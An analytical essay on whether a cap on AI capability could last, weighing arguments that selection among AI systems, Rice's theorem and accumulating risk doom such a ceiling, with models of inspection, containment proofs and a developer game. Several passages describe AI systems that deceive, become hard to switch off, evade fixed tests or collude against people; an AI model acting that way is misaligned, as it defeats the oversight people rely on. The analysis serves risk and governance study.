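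Companies also have commercial reasons to keep human workers. Ellen reports Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never develop fully autonomous AI, because the supply chains would cost too much to run, an owner can't lay off machines in a recession, and human workers cope with unusual cases and can feed and heal themselves. Krawczuk expects companies to use AI to monitor and direct workers instead of removing them all. Cheaper robots could weaken this argument. But as long as it holds, machines still depend on people, and a design that drove people away would have trouble getting spare parts.

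### Whether AI systems meet the conditions for selection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or living things.

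AI systems already meet all three conditions. Developers release many different models, and customers adapt them to their own work. New versions resemble old ones because companies reuse designs, data and training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Some models get far more users and imitators than others, and stay in service longer. Hendrycks points out that resemblance is enough, without exact copying, so even a model trained from scratch can inherit a great deal.

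But meeting the conditions doesn't determine which traits spread. One of Hendrycks's own examples is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow, unstable and insecure, while Chrome spread, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. This selection mostly gave people better browsers, because people did the selecting and could tell when a page failed to load. They are much worse at judging whether an AI system is making itself hard to replace.

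Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the formal basis for applying evolution outside biology. Let z measure some trait of a system, such as how strongly it tends to spread. Let w be the number of successors it leaves and d the average difference in the trait between a system and its successors. A bar marks an average over all systems, and E is also an average. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

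Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × d)/w̄

The first term, selection, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers all changes between a system and its successors, including deliberate correction by engineers. If engineers reduce the trait enough in each new version, the second term outweighs the first and the trait becomes rarer, even though it still helps systems spread.

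Hendrycks thinks selection among AI systems would probably overcome fixed limits, and that it would favour selfish AI. In his scenario, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, while less scrupulous companies tell theirs not to get caught. The systems told not to get caught have more options, so they do better on average and spread. He also expects selection to favour systems that only appear useful, that are hard to switch off, or that gain influence over their users.

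But he defines selfishness very broadly, as any behaviour that spreads a system's information at people's expense, with or without intent. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the word to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. A power loom was arguably selfish by this definition, so the claim that selfish systems will spread is less alarming than it sounds. The examples about deception and switching off are more worrying, because the trait that spreads in those cases also makes it harder for people to change their minds.

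Hendrycks and Ellen disagree about whether a single dominant AI would escape selection. Hendrycks mostly considers separate agents and expects competition among companies and armies to drive selection. Ellen argues that even one worldwide AI would be a population, since its hardware would be spread over many places, store different code and need constant replacement, and some variants would be better at getting reproduced. So a monopoly over all AI wouldn't end selection, although it would remove the competition between owners.

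They also expect the process to be fast, but this depends on what counts as a generation. Ellen quotes an older calculation by Yudkowsky, in which a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. If a generation is a new model release and there are four a year, the spread takes 192 years. If a generation lasts one minute, as Hendrycks imagines when AI systems edit their own code, it takes less than 13 hours. But selection can favour systems that are hard to replace only as fast as people try to replace them, and a copy that exists for one minute hasn't survived a budget review or a change of supplier.

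Ellen objects to Yudkowsky's calculation because it assumes random mutations that pass from parent to offspring. AI systems can learn changes deliberately and send them to hardware already in use, which makes evolution faster. Ellen expects human extinction within hundreds of years at most, but says that calculating actual rates is beyond him. Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg planned to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop but never did. Ellen does extrapolate exponential growth in energy use, and finds that waste heat would melt lead at the Earth's surface in under 400 years. This is a reason to expect the growth in energy use to stop, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how fast selection works.

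### Ten thousand systems

To illustrate the rate, Rutt asked Landry to suppose there were 10,000 early general AIs in 2050. Most would have no tendency to grow, but a few would, and by 2100 those few would dominate. Landry agreed that this was roughly his argument.

Neither of them gave numbers. Suppose 10 of the systems expand at a yearly rate g while the other 9,990 stay constant. The expanding ones make up half of the total after t years, where

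10 × (1 + g)ᵗ = 9,990, so t = ln(999) / ln(1 + g)

At 20 percent growth a year, this takes about 38 years, and the expanding systems make up 90 percent of the total by 2100. At 2 percent, it takes about 350 years. The expanding systems have to grow by nearly 15 percent every year for fifty years to reach even half of the total by Rutt's date of 2100.

Now suppose inspectors find and remove some of the expanding systems each year. The table also includes a case where the other systems grow too, which is more realistic while customers keep buying all kinds of AI.

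| Growth of the 10 | Growth of the rest | Share of the expanding systems removed each year | When the expanding systems are half of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 38 years |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 350 years |
| 20% | 15% | 0 | 160 years |
| 20% | 0 | 10% | 90 years |
| 20% | 0 | 25% | Never |

In the last row, the number of expanding systems shrinks by 10 percent a year, because 1.2 × 0.75 is 0.9. After 22 years only one is left. Removing one in six each year is enough to stop the growth, because 1.2 × 5/6 is 1. Inspectors who remove only 10 percent a year still gain about fifty years.

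The inspectors can't stop once they have reduced the number of expanding systems, though. If one survives when inspections end, its descendants will make up half of the total about 50 years later. Ordinary systems can also start to expand. If one does so each year, removing 25 percent of the expanding systems keeps their number at about ten for as long as the inspections continue. In this example, the process Landry describes never ends, but the expanding systems don't take over while inspections continue.

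The calculation also assumes that the inspectors keep catching the same proportion of forbidden systems. Suppose there are 100 of these systems and a yearly test catches 90 percent of them. If the test misses systems at random, 10 are left after the first year and one after the second. If it always misses the same kind of system, and those systems pass on the trait that hides them, the 10 left after the first year survive every later test and can multiply. Ellen makes this point about a system's internal checks, and expects selection to favour whatever the checks can't detect. A test that catches 90 percent in its first year may therefore be much less useful in its tenth, though inspectors can reduce the problem by changing their tests and using several unrelated ones.

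However, growth is easier to see than most kinds of misbehaviour. A population that grows by 20 percent a year needs about 20 percent more chips and electricity, and under MIRI's draft agreement nearly all large clusters would be in monitored buildings. Cotra notes that AI systems could instead shrink themselves so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but she expects those savings to run out eventually, after which the population would need more machines.

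The growth rates wouldn't stay fixed either. Ellen gives the example of the gene variant behind sickle cell disease, which protects people where malaria is common and only harms them where it isn't. Whether a trait helps an AI system spread also depends on the system's surroundings, some of which governments control. If operators had to pay for an outside audit each time they enlarged a system, a tendency to expand would be less of an advantage.

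### From more machines to more capable ones

Even if the expanding systems win, the illustration shows only that there are more of them. A ceiling limits what each system can do, so 90,000 copies of a system below the ceiling are each still below it. Landry's remark that the machines could be a tenth as smart as people counts against his argument here, because if systems that weak can take over the world's industry, selection need not make them any smarter.

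Selection can even favour less capable systems. A small model that runs on a phone may spread much further than a large one that needs a data centre. A company that wants to sort invoices does better with the cheapest model that can do so than with one that can also prove theorems. Hendrycks lists efficiency and simplicity, along with accuracy, among the properties that affect how far a system spreads.

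Buyers often want more capability, so most developers would build systems just under the limit. The most successful would be those whose systems scored below it in inspections but were slightly more capable in use. Selection would produce this result even without cheating, because developers who tried many designs and kept the ones that passed inspection and sold well would tend to keep designs that the test underestimated. A regulator who wanted no system above the true limit would have to set the official limit lower.

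Selection also threatens control over AI, and does so more directly than it threatens the ceiling. People want a ceiling so that they can still overrule their AI systems and switch them off. Suppose weak systems run most of a country's power, transport and food supply, and nobody remembers how to do without them. Every system would pass its inspection, but the government couldn't switch them all off without causing a famine. This would be very close to what Landry fears, and a limit on each system's capability would not have prevented it.

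### What selection did to bacteria

The best record of selection's effects over a very long run comes from bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors, each in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day his team moves one hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold over six to seven generations. The team freezes samples every 500 generations so it can revive old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants. Nobody chooses which traits to favor, and the bacteria that reproduce fastest in the flask become common.

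Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013) that after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70 percent faster than their ancestors in direct competition. Most of that gain came early, but a curve that keeps rising, though ever more slowly, fitted the later gains better than one that levels off. This supports Landry on one point, since selection kept producing improvements for tens of thousands of generations in an environment that hardly changed.

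All twelve populations of bacteria lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar that wasn't in the flasks. After about 31,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the first day. The other eleven, which had citrate for just as long, didn't. If AI systems behaved like this, selection would make them steadily better at spreading in the conditions they face, strip away abilities that didn't help, and occasionally produce one that nobody had predicted. Such a rare jump is a problem for a ceiling because years of stable test results wouldn't rule it out.

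AI should adapt much faster per generation than the bacteria did, because engineers change AI systems on purpose and can copy a good idea into every product within months, whereas the bacteria depended on random mutations. But nobody in the laboratory removed the fast growers, so the experiment doesn't show how selection fares against inspectors. The bacteria also stayed in their flasks for decades while they evolved, but they had no way out for selection to favor, and nobody would have made money by letting them out.

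### Overriding selection

Bostrom considered a similar danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), in which beings that spend some of their effort on what people value, such as art, humour and play, lose out to beings that spend everything on competing. He thought that preventing this would require deliberate control over evolution, which would require a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a machine or a democratic world government. Since it would have no rival, it could forbid or tax the traits that would otherwise win.

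In the example of the 10,000 systems, a singleton would have to remove at least one expanding system in six each year, or penalize expansion enough to cancel its advantage. This job is demanding but limited, and governments already do similar work to control contagious diseases in farm animals. To keep the ceiling, the singleton would have to be an agreement among governments, because a machine powerful enough to do the job alone would be above the ceiling, as Goertzel's AI Nanny would have been.

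Hendrycks also thinks that unprecedented global and economic coordination could thwart natural selection. One of his suggestions is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that work with people to restrain any system that tries to dominate. The group fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, and the result would be catastrophic if the group colluded against people. A capability ceiling would help with the first problem by keeping any one system from getting far ahead of the rest. It would help less with the second, since many weak systems can also collude. Hendrycks also expects selection to work against the partnership once AI systems can do things more efficiently without people.

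Others argue that a capable AI with good aims would notice if some of its parts were drifting towards growth for its own sake, and would correct them. A commenter on Petillo's summary said that only an incompetent superintelligence would let this drift happen, because it could have devoted more of its processing to monitoring. Petillo answered that it would fail because the task is impossible, so using its resources better wouldn't help. He also compares the drift to cancer, where the immune system destroys most cancerous cells but some survive and kill the body. He leaves open whether an AI would do better or worse than the immune system.

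The analogy can also be read more hopefully. A human body usually suppresses selection among its own cells for many decades without understanding what it is doing. A ceiling that lasted that long would be enough for Aguirre's purpose.

One reader of Ellen's essay thinks that if technology stopped advancing today, cultures that put reproduction above everything else would dominate human society within a few thousand generations, even though people now don't want that. The reader expects a superintelligence to correct errors so well that the effect of selection might not be measurable before the sun dies. A ceiling rules out superintelligence, so defenders of the ceiling have to rely on people, with help from moderately capable AI, to hold selection back.

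A ceiling leaves less to correct, though. Another reader pointed out that computers already copy software perfectly an enormous number of times a day, so random copying errors won't make AI evolve. A third proposed having a fixed central system with many backups control changeable systems that weren't fully autonomous. Ellen agrees that a system can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. He thinks the trouble comes from systems that keep learning, replace their hardware and connect to new things, since unchanged code can have different effects in new surroundings. But he also says an AI that has stopped learning isn't fully autonomous by his definition. Freezing approved models would therefore remove one of the main sources of variation in his argument, although people would still choose which frozen models to copy.

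Ellen argues that some evolution is unavoidable even so. To deny it, he says, one would have to assume that among quadrillions of variants not one ever has the slightest advantage. Some variant probably does have an advantage in any large population of machines that keep changing, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Some bacteria in a hospital always have an advantage over others, and the hospital can still keep infections rare if it cleans often enough. He would need to show that the advantage is larger than the rate of correction, but he estimates neither.

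Ellen answers those who trust intelligence to win with the example of toxoplasma, a parasite that changes the brains of infected rats so that they lose their fear of the smell of cats. The cats that eat the rats become the parasite's next host. A tiny piece of code can therefore redirect a much more capable creature. But Ellen sees a flaw in the comparison, because variants that spread through an AI population might help the machines that carry them. Evolution maintains an immune system because it helps the body survive. In evolutionary terms, he says, people who impose a safety restriction on machines for their own benefit would be the parasites. The restriction would make the machines less able to survive and reproduce, so he expects selection to remove it.

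This is Ellen's strongest answer, but it assumes that the machines no longer need people. As long as people supply the electricity and spare parts, a system that ignores its restrictions risks losing both, so selection favors systems that obey, much as dogs that bit their owners probably left fewer puppies. Selection could support a ceiling for as long as people can detect violations and are willing to switch off systems they find useful. If machines came to run their own supply chains, the same restrictions would only slow them down, and selection would work against the ceiling.

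## Whether a ceiling must fail in the end

Landry and Ellen think that a ceiling on general AI must fail. Two arguments could support this claim. The impossibility argument is that nobody can control a general AI even in principle, because control requires predictions that no computer can make. The accumulation argument is that every safeguard has some chance of failing each year, so over enough years failure becomes certain. If the impossibility argument worked, nobody could rely on a ceiling even on its first day, but the accumulation argument is compatible with a ceiling that holds for centuries.

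### Five requirements of control

In his second conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry listed five things that anyone controlling an AI system has to do:

1. Know what inputs the system will receive.
2. Have a model of how the system works inside.
3. Use the model to predict what the system will do with those inputs.
4. Compare the predicted outputs with a standard of safety.
5. Block the inputs or outputs that would violate the standard.

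Landry says that control fails if any of the five steps fails, and that each step has to be accurate enough to meet the kind of threshold aviation regulators set for aircraft. He thinks none of them is that accurate. Errors at the five steps also compound. If each step worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would work at once only about 77 percent of the time.

But people can often control a system without predicting what it will do. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to answer appointment requests. Patients can write anything, and nobody fully understands the network inside, so the hospital fails at least the first two requirements. But if the software only lets the AI pick a free slot, the worst it can do is book the wrong appointment. That may still hurt a patient, but it doesn't threaten the hospital. A 13-amp fuse similarly cuts off excess current without a model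 of the appliance.

This gets harder as the AI's outputs become more complex. If it writes programs and letters, someone has to judge whether each one is harmful, which again requires prediction and comparison. An automatic limit on capability, like a fuse, would need a quantity that is easy to measure and closely tied to what a system can do. Training computation is easy enough to measure, but it becomes a less reliable guide to capability every year as methods improve.

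### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry bases much of his case on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

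The theorem follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. Suppose someone had a checker for some property, and suppose that a program that runs forever without giving any output lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works with the roles swapped.) Choose a program Q that has the property. Then take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that does the following with whatever input y it receives:

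1. It runs M on w and ignores the result.
2. If that run ends, it does whatever Q would do with y.

If M stops on w, the new program behaves like Q, so it has the property. If M never stops, the new program never gives an output, so it lacks the property. Running the checker on the new program would therefore determine whether M stops on w. No algorithm can determine this for every M and w, so the checker can't exist.

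Never giving anyone a working recipe for a nerve agent is a property of this kind, so no algorithm can check it for all programs. But the theorem still allows for a ceiling in many cases.

Inspectors can add a time limit. Suppose a system may solve at most 300 of 500 test problems, with an hour for each. Inspectors can check this by running the system for up to 500 hours. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the rule depends on how long the program takes as well as on what it outputs, and the time limit stops any run that would otherwise go on forever. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's description. Inspectors can count a model's weights, for example.

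They can also verify particular programs and restricted classes of programs. For example, a program that prints 7 whatever its input will never print a password. An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word fragment it writes, so it always stops if the length of its answers is limited. Inspectors could in principle try every prompt on a frozen copy. The obstacle is the number of prompts, not Rice's theorem. With 100,000 possible fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 fragments. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, and compares the difficulty to that of chess, which has a finite number of positions, roughly 10⁴⁴, but far too many to search.

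A regulator can also refuse any system that nobody has proved safe. Compilers for many programming languages already do this for certain errors, such as treating text as a number. They reject some programs that would have run perfectly, but no program they accept contains the error. Rice's theorem implies that a regulator following such a rule will reject some safe systems. Today it would reject a great many safe neural networks, because nobody can prove much about their behaviour. The rule is more practical for simple claims about the surrounding software, such as that it can't open a network connection.

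### Bridges and a million tests

Rutt argued that Rice's theorem isn't very relevant to AI systems, comparing them to bridges, which engineers build without certainty. Landry answered with a comparison to infinite sums. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2, while 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … never settles on any value. He thinks calculations about bridges are like the first sum, because more work gives a better approximation, but that no approximation exists for AI systems. As he reads Rice's theorem, nobody can say in the general case whether a system will be even 10 percent aligned for ten minutes.

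That claim is much stronger than the theorem. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program. It doesn't limit how well we can estimate one program's failure rate, and Rutt described doing this by sending a language model a million test prompts and studying the results. If the prompts are a random sample of real use and none of them produces a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. More tests without a failure would lower that figure. A rate of 3 in a million may still be too high, since a system that answers a billion prompts a day could fail 3,000 times a day. But the estimate is an approximation of the kind Landry says nobody can have.

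Landry's point about what happens after the test is better. The estimate is good only while real prompts resemble the test prompts. Users change what they ask, and a system's published answers influence its successors, so the outputs shape the inputs. Landry argues that nobody can then know in advance which features of the inputs to sample, and that the feedback could settle into a catastrophic pattern.

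So a safety estimate for an AI system goes out of date. Inspectors can repeat the tests for each new version, just as bridge inspectors come back when traffic gets heavier. But they might still miss harm that builds up over decades across many systems, because it wouldn't appear in a test of any one of them. Similarly, the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which Rutt also mentioned, didn't allow for the way it would move in the wind, and it twisted itself apart in 1940. Engineers learned from the collapse and built better bridges, but people might not get a second attempt if a general AI escaped control completely. The comparison with bridges therefore supports a ceiling best where failures are small enough to learn from.

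### The proof that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the halting problem to dangerous machines. They define a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running program R on data D harms humans. To show that no algorithm can compute it, they describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs another program T on an input I and then harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm that computed Harm would also solve the halting problem. Since they treat computing Harm as part of the containment problem, they conclude that containment is incomputable as well.

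The proof applies only if the contained machine can run any program, the machine can take the harmful step, and the guard is required to be right in every case. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, but he notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

Changing any of these conditions avoids the problem. If no program may run for more than an hour, the guard can run T for an hour without the harmful step and refuse permission if T stops. Or the operator can remove the harmful step by keeping the machine disconnected from anything that could hurt anyone, and then it doesn't matter whether T stops. Isolation is hard to achieve with a useful general AI, because people read its output and act on it. How much damage the AI could do that way depends on how persuasive it is and what its readers have access to, and computability theory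 can't determine either.

The proof also has little to do with intelligence. With enough memory, a home computer from 1985 could run HaltHarm, and no algorithm could predict in every case whether the program would reach the harmful step. People kept such computers safe by being careful about what they connected to them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a moderately capable AI is easier to contain than a superintelligence, or that either is impossible to contain.

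### Certifying a system that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita's preprint extends Rice's theorem to systems that revise themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns any program into its next version, and call a program safe if it has some chosen property. A program that never gives an output counts as unsafe here. He makes three assumptions about Φ:

- What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, and not on how someone wrote it.
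- A program that never gives an output is still unsafe after the revision.
- At least one safe program becomes unsafe.

Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a revision changes its status. The proof treats "keeps its status under Φ" as a property of what a program does. The program that never gives an output has this property and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it, so the property is non-trivial and Rice's theorem applies.

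Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and determine whether its next version will be safe. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and a revision deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe at its first revision, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right every time. The only hard part of this example is determining whether the program was safe to begin with.

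For some other revisions, his conclusion is true. Suppose a program is safe if it answers input 0, and the revision makes it treat 0 the way it used to treat 1. Knowing that the original program answers input 0 doesn't help determine whether it answers input 1, and no algorithm can determine that in every case. So the difficulty depends on which revisions the developers allow. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if they allow only a small, fixed set of changes. He considers the lost capacity for self-improvement a drawback, but for supporters of a ceiling it is part of the purpose.

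He also concludes that only narrow AI can be permanently certified as safe. But he counts a system as narrow once its behaviour has stopped changing, so a frozen chatbot that gives legal advice, writes software and plans meals would be narrow. If "general" is used in its ordinary sense, the result favours a ceiling, because freezing approved systems removes the obstacle to certifying them permanently.

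One objection to all these theorems is that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita replies that, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a statement holds in all finite structures. Inspectors could check one particular machine, but not all the machines that a growing system might become. If hardware is capped, there are only finitely many configurations to check, so the task becomes possible in principle, though it would still take hopelessly long.

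Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AGI supervise the first wouldn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to check everything the first one does would have to be a self-modifying AGI itself and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Landry similarly cites Rice's theorem to argue that machines can't replace human oversight. But a supervisor doesn't have to modify itself to be powerful. A compiler can process any program in its language without changing its own code. A supervisor with frozen code would still miss some things, but people wouldn't have to worry about it changing itself.

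His last theorem is that, whatever finite set of tests an inspector fixes in advance, some system will behave well on those tests and badly elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. But the proof depends on the tests being fixed in advance. If inspectors instead draw 500 prompts at random after they receive a system, and the system misbehaves on 1 percent of prompts, they have a 99.3 percent chance of catching it. If it misbehaves on one prompt in a million, their chance is only about 1 in 2,000. Random tests are therefore likely to miss rare faults, which is a serious weakness if a single failure could be irreversible.

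These results limit certainty, as Löb's theorem does for agents that must prove their successors safe. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

### When small risks add up

The accumulation argument starts from the ceiling's hazard rate, its chance of failing in a given year. Write h₁ for the rate in the first year, h₂ for the second, and so on. The chance that the ceiling lasts T years is

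S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

If a ceiling has a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year, its median life is 69 years, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 0.004 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, the median is 693 years. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time, so the ceiling is certain to fail eventually.

The hazard rate can fall over time. Suppose it is 1 percent a year for the first 50 years, 0.5 percent for the next 50, and keeps halving every 50 years. The yearly hazards then add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. When the yearly hazards are small, the chance of survival is close to e raised to minus their sum, so the ceiling has about a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of never failing. If failure isn't certain in any single year, eventual failure is certain only when the yearly hazards add up without limit.

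A ceiling can still be certain to fail in the end even if its hazard rate falls towards zero. All the examples in the table start at 1 percent, and t is the year number.

| How the yearly hazard changes | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 50 years | 74% | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/(99 + t) | 77% | 50% | 9% | 0 |
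| Halves every 50 years | 74% | 47% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls as 1/(9 + t)² | 92% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

After a thousand years, the hazard in the third row is below 0.1 percent a year, but the ceiling still fails eventually because the sum 1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 + … grows without limit. In the last row, the hazard falls so fast that nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades.

To show that a ceiling must fail, Landry would have to show that the yearly hazard can't fall fast enough for its sum over all years to stay finite. He expects the hazard to rise as leaks add up, but some leaks stay closed once fixed. Neither he nor Ellen has estimated the hazard or its trend. For a government planning thirty years ahead, the trend matters much less than the starting level, since four of the five examples give the ceiling almost the same chance of lasting thirty years.

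The model also makes every failure permanent. Suppose someone breaches the ceiling in 10 percent of years, and people detect and reverse nine breaches out of ten. The chance of a permanent failure is then only 1 percent a year. Landry's side assumes that nobody could reverse a breach, which is plausible for machinery that can make its own parts. But a system that has only just passed the ceiling probably still needs people to supply its chips and electricity, and the authorities could cut off both if they found it early. How long they would have to do so depends on how quickly the system could become self-sufficient.

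Uncertainty about the hazard rate makes very long survival more likely than the average rate would suggest. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be a constant 0.1 percent or a constant 2 percent a year. At the average rate of 1.05 percent, a ceiling has about a 0.003 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But at 0.1 percent the chance is 37 percent, so the overall chance is about 18 percent. Survival for a few centuries would also be strong evidence for the lower rate.

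### Copies that correct each other

Work on lock-in gives a reason to think the hazard rate could become extremely low. Stafforini and Vandermerwe, in a definition collected in *What is lock-in?*, call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make extreme forms of lock-in technologically feasible. They think people could preserve detailed specifications of values or goals perfectly and build institutions out of AGI systems that would competently pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

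Human institutions change partly because the people in them die, and their successors understand the rules differently or care less about them. An institution that ran on software could keep the same staff indefinitely. It could also store copies of its rules in several places and use them to undo any change, whatever its cause.

Suppose an authority keeps three copies of a rule, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption in a given year, independently of the others. Once a year, software compares the copies and restores whichever version the majority share. (Corrupted copies count as a wrong majority even if they don't match each other.) The rule is lost only if at least two of the three copies go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is

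3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

which is 0.03 percent. With five copies, at least three have to go wrong, and the chance is about 0.001 percent.

| Copies | Chance of losing the rule in a year | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | about 2,300 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 70,000 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | about 2 million years |

So a few extra copies turn an unreliable record into one that could outlast any human institution, as long as the software keeps comparing them. If it didn't compare the three copies for a century, each would have a 63 percent chance of being corrupt, and there would be a 70 percent chance that at least two were corrupt, which is worse than the risk with a single copy.

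This arithmetic shows that small errors need not accumulate if an institution corrects them faster than they appear. But it is much less certain that being able to store a rule means being able to keep a society stable for millions of years. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's series on the subject and calls the main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", although the same writer argues that AI could make societies stable for billions of years.

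### Shared faults and changing conditions

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but real copies often don't. Five data centres may run the same operating system, buy from the same supplier, or obey the same government. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that one event corrupts every copy at once, the median life is at most 693 years, however many copies there are. Keeping the copies on different hardware and software, under rival governments, would reduce the shared risk but make it harder to agree on what counts as a correct copy.

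Besides storage, Finnveden and colleagues devote separate sections to how institutions drift, how an AI should interpret its goals, how to verify its loyalty, and how to survive natural disasters and hostile groups. A ceiling would face all of these problems. Every copy of a rule forbidding systems that "could overpower the people who run them" could keep the same wording for ten thousand years while officials gradually interpreted it to allow more. Something similar has happened to national constitutions, whose text survives in many copies while courts change what it means in practice.

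Some rules are certain to fail if they are never changed. A fixed cap on training computation, for example, would gradually become useless as algorithms improved. The authority therefore has to revise the cap, and each revision is a chance for a mistake or for successful lobbying. If each yearly revision had a 0.5 percent chance of setting the cap disastrously high, the ceiling's median life would be only 138 years, even if the rule were preserved perfectly between revisions.

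The authority needs to preserve the purpose of the rule and the ability to apply it to new circumstances. An AI could help, and one with frozen weights wouldn't drift. But it would become worse at judging technology developed after its training, and retraining it would bring back the risk of changing its goals. Ellen's objection that unchanged code can have different effects in new surroundings applies to an AI inspector as well as to the systems it inspects.

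### An enforcer above the ceiling

Lock-in on the scale that Finnveden and colleagues describe may also require a system that the ceiling forbids. Under Riedel's own definition in *What is lock-in?*, values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton with stable values. If the singleton were a machine, it would be above the ceiling, like Goertzel's AI Nanny, and the ceiling would protect people from other systems but not from this one, which would be the most dangerous.

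If the enforcer stays below the ceiling, the argument for millions of years of stability is much weaker. Many moderately capable systems working with human inspectors might still enforce the ceiling, because a forbidden project would probably start with fewer chips and would need people to run it. But they would have to find the project before it produced something that could outwit or outfight them. Extra copies of the rule don't help them find it, so the hazard rate can't fall below the chance that a project stays hidden long enough to succeed.

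Someone also has to control whoever enforces the ceiling. When Rutt suggested that people could watch an AI-run economy minute by minute and step in if it began to go wrong, Landry replied that this visibility is itself a form of power, and that those who have it could use it for their own benefit. An authority with the sole right to decide which AI systems may exist could also abuse its power, and if its decisions could never be undone, the abuses would be permanent.

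Aguirre and Goertzel both allow for people to move on to stronger AI eventually. But if people can repeal a ceiling when they are ready, they can also repeal it too early. Its hazard rate therefore can't be zero, and making it nearly zero would mean no longer letting the people who live under the ceiling decide whether to repeal it.

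## How long developers and governments could hold a ceiling

A ceiling that has to last only two years, or ten, can have a hazard rate well above zero and still serve its purpose. If it fails in that time, the most likely reason is that somebody decided to exceed it. A developer with a more capable model can take customers from its competitors, and a government with one can gain on its rivals. Each may want everybody to stop but not want to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position this way, and a simple model from game theory helps to work out what could change it.

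### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B have agreed to a ceiling, and each decides privately whether to keep to it. The table shows each developer's monthly gain, with A's first, in invented units that combine profit, influence and safety.

| | B keeps to the ceiling | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the ceiling | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A exceeds it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps to the ceiling, A gets 5 by exceeding it and 3 by keeping to it. If B exceeds it, A gets 1 by exceeding it too and 0 by keeping to it. Each does better by exceeding the ceiling, whatever the other does, so both exceed it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping to it.

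Penalties change this if they are large enough and inspectors catch enough violations. If inspectors catch a violation with probability p and the penalty is F, a developer that exceeds the ceiling alone can expect 5 − pF, so it gains nothing by doing so once pF reaches 2. Inspectors therefore have to catch one violation in five if the penalty is 10, and half of them if it is 4.

Fast detection helps even without a fine. Suppose the agreement runs for 24 months, and B abandons it as soon as it finds A cheating, after which both get 1 a month. A gets 72 in total if it never cheats. If it cheats from the first day and B finds out after three months, A gets 5 a month for three months and 1 a month for the other 21, which makes 36. A would have to hide the violation for more than a year to gain from cheating.

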